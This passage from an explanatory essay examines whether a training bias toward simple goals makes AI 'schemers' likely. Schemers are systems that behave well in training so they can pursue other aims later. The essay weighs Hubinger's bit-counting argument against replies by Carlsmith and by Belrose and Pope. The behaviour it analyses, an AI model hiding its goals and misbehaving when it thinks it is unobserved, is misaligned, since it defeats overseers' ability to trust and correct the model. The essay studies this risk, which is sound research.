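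A function that answers yes or no to every combination of answers to seven yes-or-no questions can be written as a string of 128 bits. There are 2^128 such strings, and researchers can apply the Lempel–Ziv measure to each. Carlsmith (2023), in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, discusses experiments of this type, in which random parameters produce simpler functions more often. He suspects that the theorem usually cited to explain them is trivial because, for any set of probabilities, some code makes the probable functions simple, as Sterkenburg observed of priors. But the Lempel–Ziv measure isn't designed around the network's probabilities. The random grid shows that probability and simplicity by this measure don't always match, so their match in networks is informative.

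Training could still change which functions are common. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes a study that tested this by comparing how likely gradient descent is to find a given solution with how likely random parameters that fit the examples are to produce it. The two probabilities were similar. If this holds generally, much of the bias comes from the network's design rather than the details of training. The title of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) refers to such a bias.

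Simplicity can determine which function is learned only when the candidates fit the data about equally well. Suppose random parameters compute function f a million times as often as function g. If f gets some of the examples wrong and g gets them all right, a network trained until it makes no errors will compute g rather than f. Hubinger gives an example in which two rules fit the data equally well. A network learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, so it could classify by colour or by shape. When the colours are swapped, it classifies by colour.

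A network trained on human writing gets much of its content from that writing, just as most of what an adult remembers comes from experience. Its mind-like qualities may therefore reflect the minds of the writers more than any general preference for simple minds.

### Whether simple aims make scheming likely

A company that trains a system to act on the company's aims may produce a system that shares those aims, or it may produce a *schemer*, which has different aims and behaves well during training so that it can pursue them later. The two behave alike in training, so the training data don't determine which one results. Hubinger argued in 2022 that simplicity favours the schemer.

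He measures a network's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down what it does, and divides this code into a model of the world, a procedure for achieving goals and the goal itself. He assumes that every successful system needs about the same world model and procedure, so only the goal's length differs. A system that shares the company's aim must contain all of that aim. A system that tries to find out what the company wants needs instructions for identifying the right source. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all such goals give it a reason to behave well for now.

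Suppose the company's aim takes 500 bits, the instructions for finding it out take 200, and the simplest long-term goal takes 50. If training favoured short code as strongly as the universal prior does, the schemer would be 2^150 times more probable than its nearest rival. A more complicated company aim would increase the first two figures but not the 50 bits for the long-term goal, so Hubinger expected the schemer's advantage to grow with the complexity of the company's aim. He thought systems trained only to predict text would probably not be schemers, since prediction is a fairly simple aim.

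This argument applies only if training reaches much the same result whatever path it takes. Hubinger thought this was slightly more likely than not, and has a separate argument for the case where the path matters. He didn't know whether the schemer's advantage was closer to 10 bits or 10,000.

He also accepted that a schemer needs more computation, because it has to work out that behaving well serves its goal. A bias towards fast programs, like that of the speed prior, would therefore make schemers less likely. But he doubted that such a bias would produce capable systems. In one experiment on translation, networks that were just large enough to fit their training data did worst on new data. Hubinger treats a network's size as a measure of how much computation it does, but size also limits how long a program the network can contain, so the experiment is weak evidence that a bias towards simplicity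 works better than one towards speed.

### How many bits a simple aim saves

Carlsmith replied that the saving might be very small. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters uses 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts like honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, so leaving one out would save at most a millionth of the network. But a schemer has to understand honesty to appear honest, so its only saving comes from using a different concept as a goal.

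If the network has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer with a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion of a trillion-parameter network. Carlsmith adds that a schemer's extra reasoning about when to behave well might take parameters too. He concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals, but the difference may be tiny.

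Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on how strongly training favours simplicity. Under the universal prior, that difference makes the schemer about 10^15 times more probable, however large the network is. If the bias were as weak as the one for RNA folding, with a = 0.32 and comparable units, the factor would be about 65,000. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training selects systems in proportion to their simplicity, so he can regard 50 parameters as negligible. Hubinger's argument works only if the bias is fairly strong, and the experiments on simple functions don't measure how strong it is for goals.

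Carlsmith also points out that if training selects strongly for simple goals and the path training takes doesn't matter, a system trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximize hydrogen, just because that goal is simplest. He finds this implausible. One could avoid this prediction by assuming that training makes concepts such as gold coins easier to use as goals, but training would then do the same for the goal the company intended.

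There is another reason to separate simple beliefs from simple goals. Preferring simple patterns helps a network predict the world because the world has simple patterns. This may explain why successful networks have that preference, but it doesn't explain why they would have simple goals, since according to Carlsmith there is no "true goal" for a network to discover as it discovers patterns in the world.

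### Simple goals and simple behaviour

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected to the whole approach in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Their main target was a related argument, that schemers are likely because many different goals can lead to scheming. They replied that the same reasoning would predict that networks learn nothing general. For example, a network trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers could give any answers to the other 99,999,008. Almost every function that fits the 992 examples gets nearly all the others wrong, yet trained networks learn to answer new problems.

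The example shows that counting functions equally is a bad way to predict the result of training, but it doesn't show that schemers are improbable. A function that fails at addition does badly on new test problems, while a schemer does well on any test that it can't distinguish from training. Neural networks could therefore succeed on such tests whether or not training produces schemers.

Belrose and Pope object that if we choose the measure of simplicity to fit what is likely, calling schemers simple just repeats that they are likely. If "simple" refers instead to the biases that researchers have observed in networks, they think the evidence counts against schemers. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, but a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it can misbehave without being caught. They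 also argue that networks behave like collections of shallower networks, which would have difficulty with a schemer's long chains of reasoning.

They also reject Hubinger's division of the code. In their view, a network learns many habits that apply in different situations, and people describe the resulting behaviour as aimed at a goal. They think the network contains no separate goal that training could swap for a shorter one. If they are right, a goal's length has no direct effect on how likely training is to produce it.

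Hubinger's argument concerns the simplicity of the code inside the network, while much of the evidence from neural networks concerns the simplicity of the function they compute, which is their behaviour. A short goal can lead to complicated behaviour, much as a short program can produce the digits of π, so a schemer could have low K and high K̃. The experiments find a bias towards low K̃, but they don't show that networks favour short internal programs whose behaviour looks complicated, which Hubinger's argument requires. They don't rule out such a preference either, because they used functions far simpler than a schemer's behaviour.

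Finding a schemer wouldn't settle the dispute, because it might have learned to scheme from its training text or from badly chosen rewards. A more direct test would be to train many systems that differ only in how complicated their intended aim is. If Hubinger is right, scheming should become more common as the aim gets more complicated, even when all the systems understand their aims equally well.
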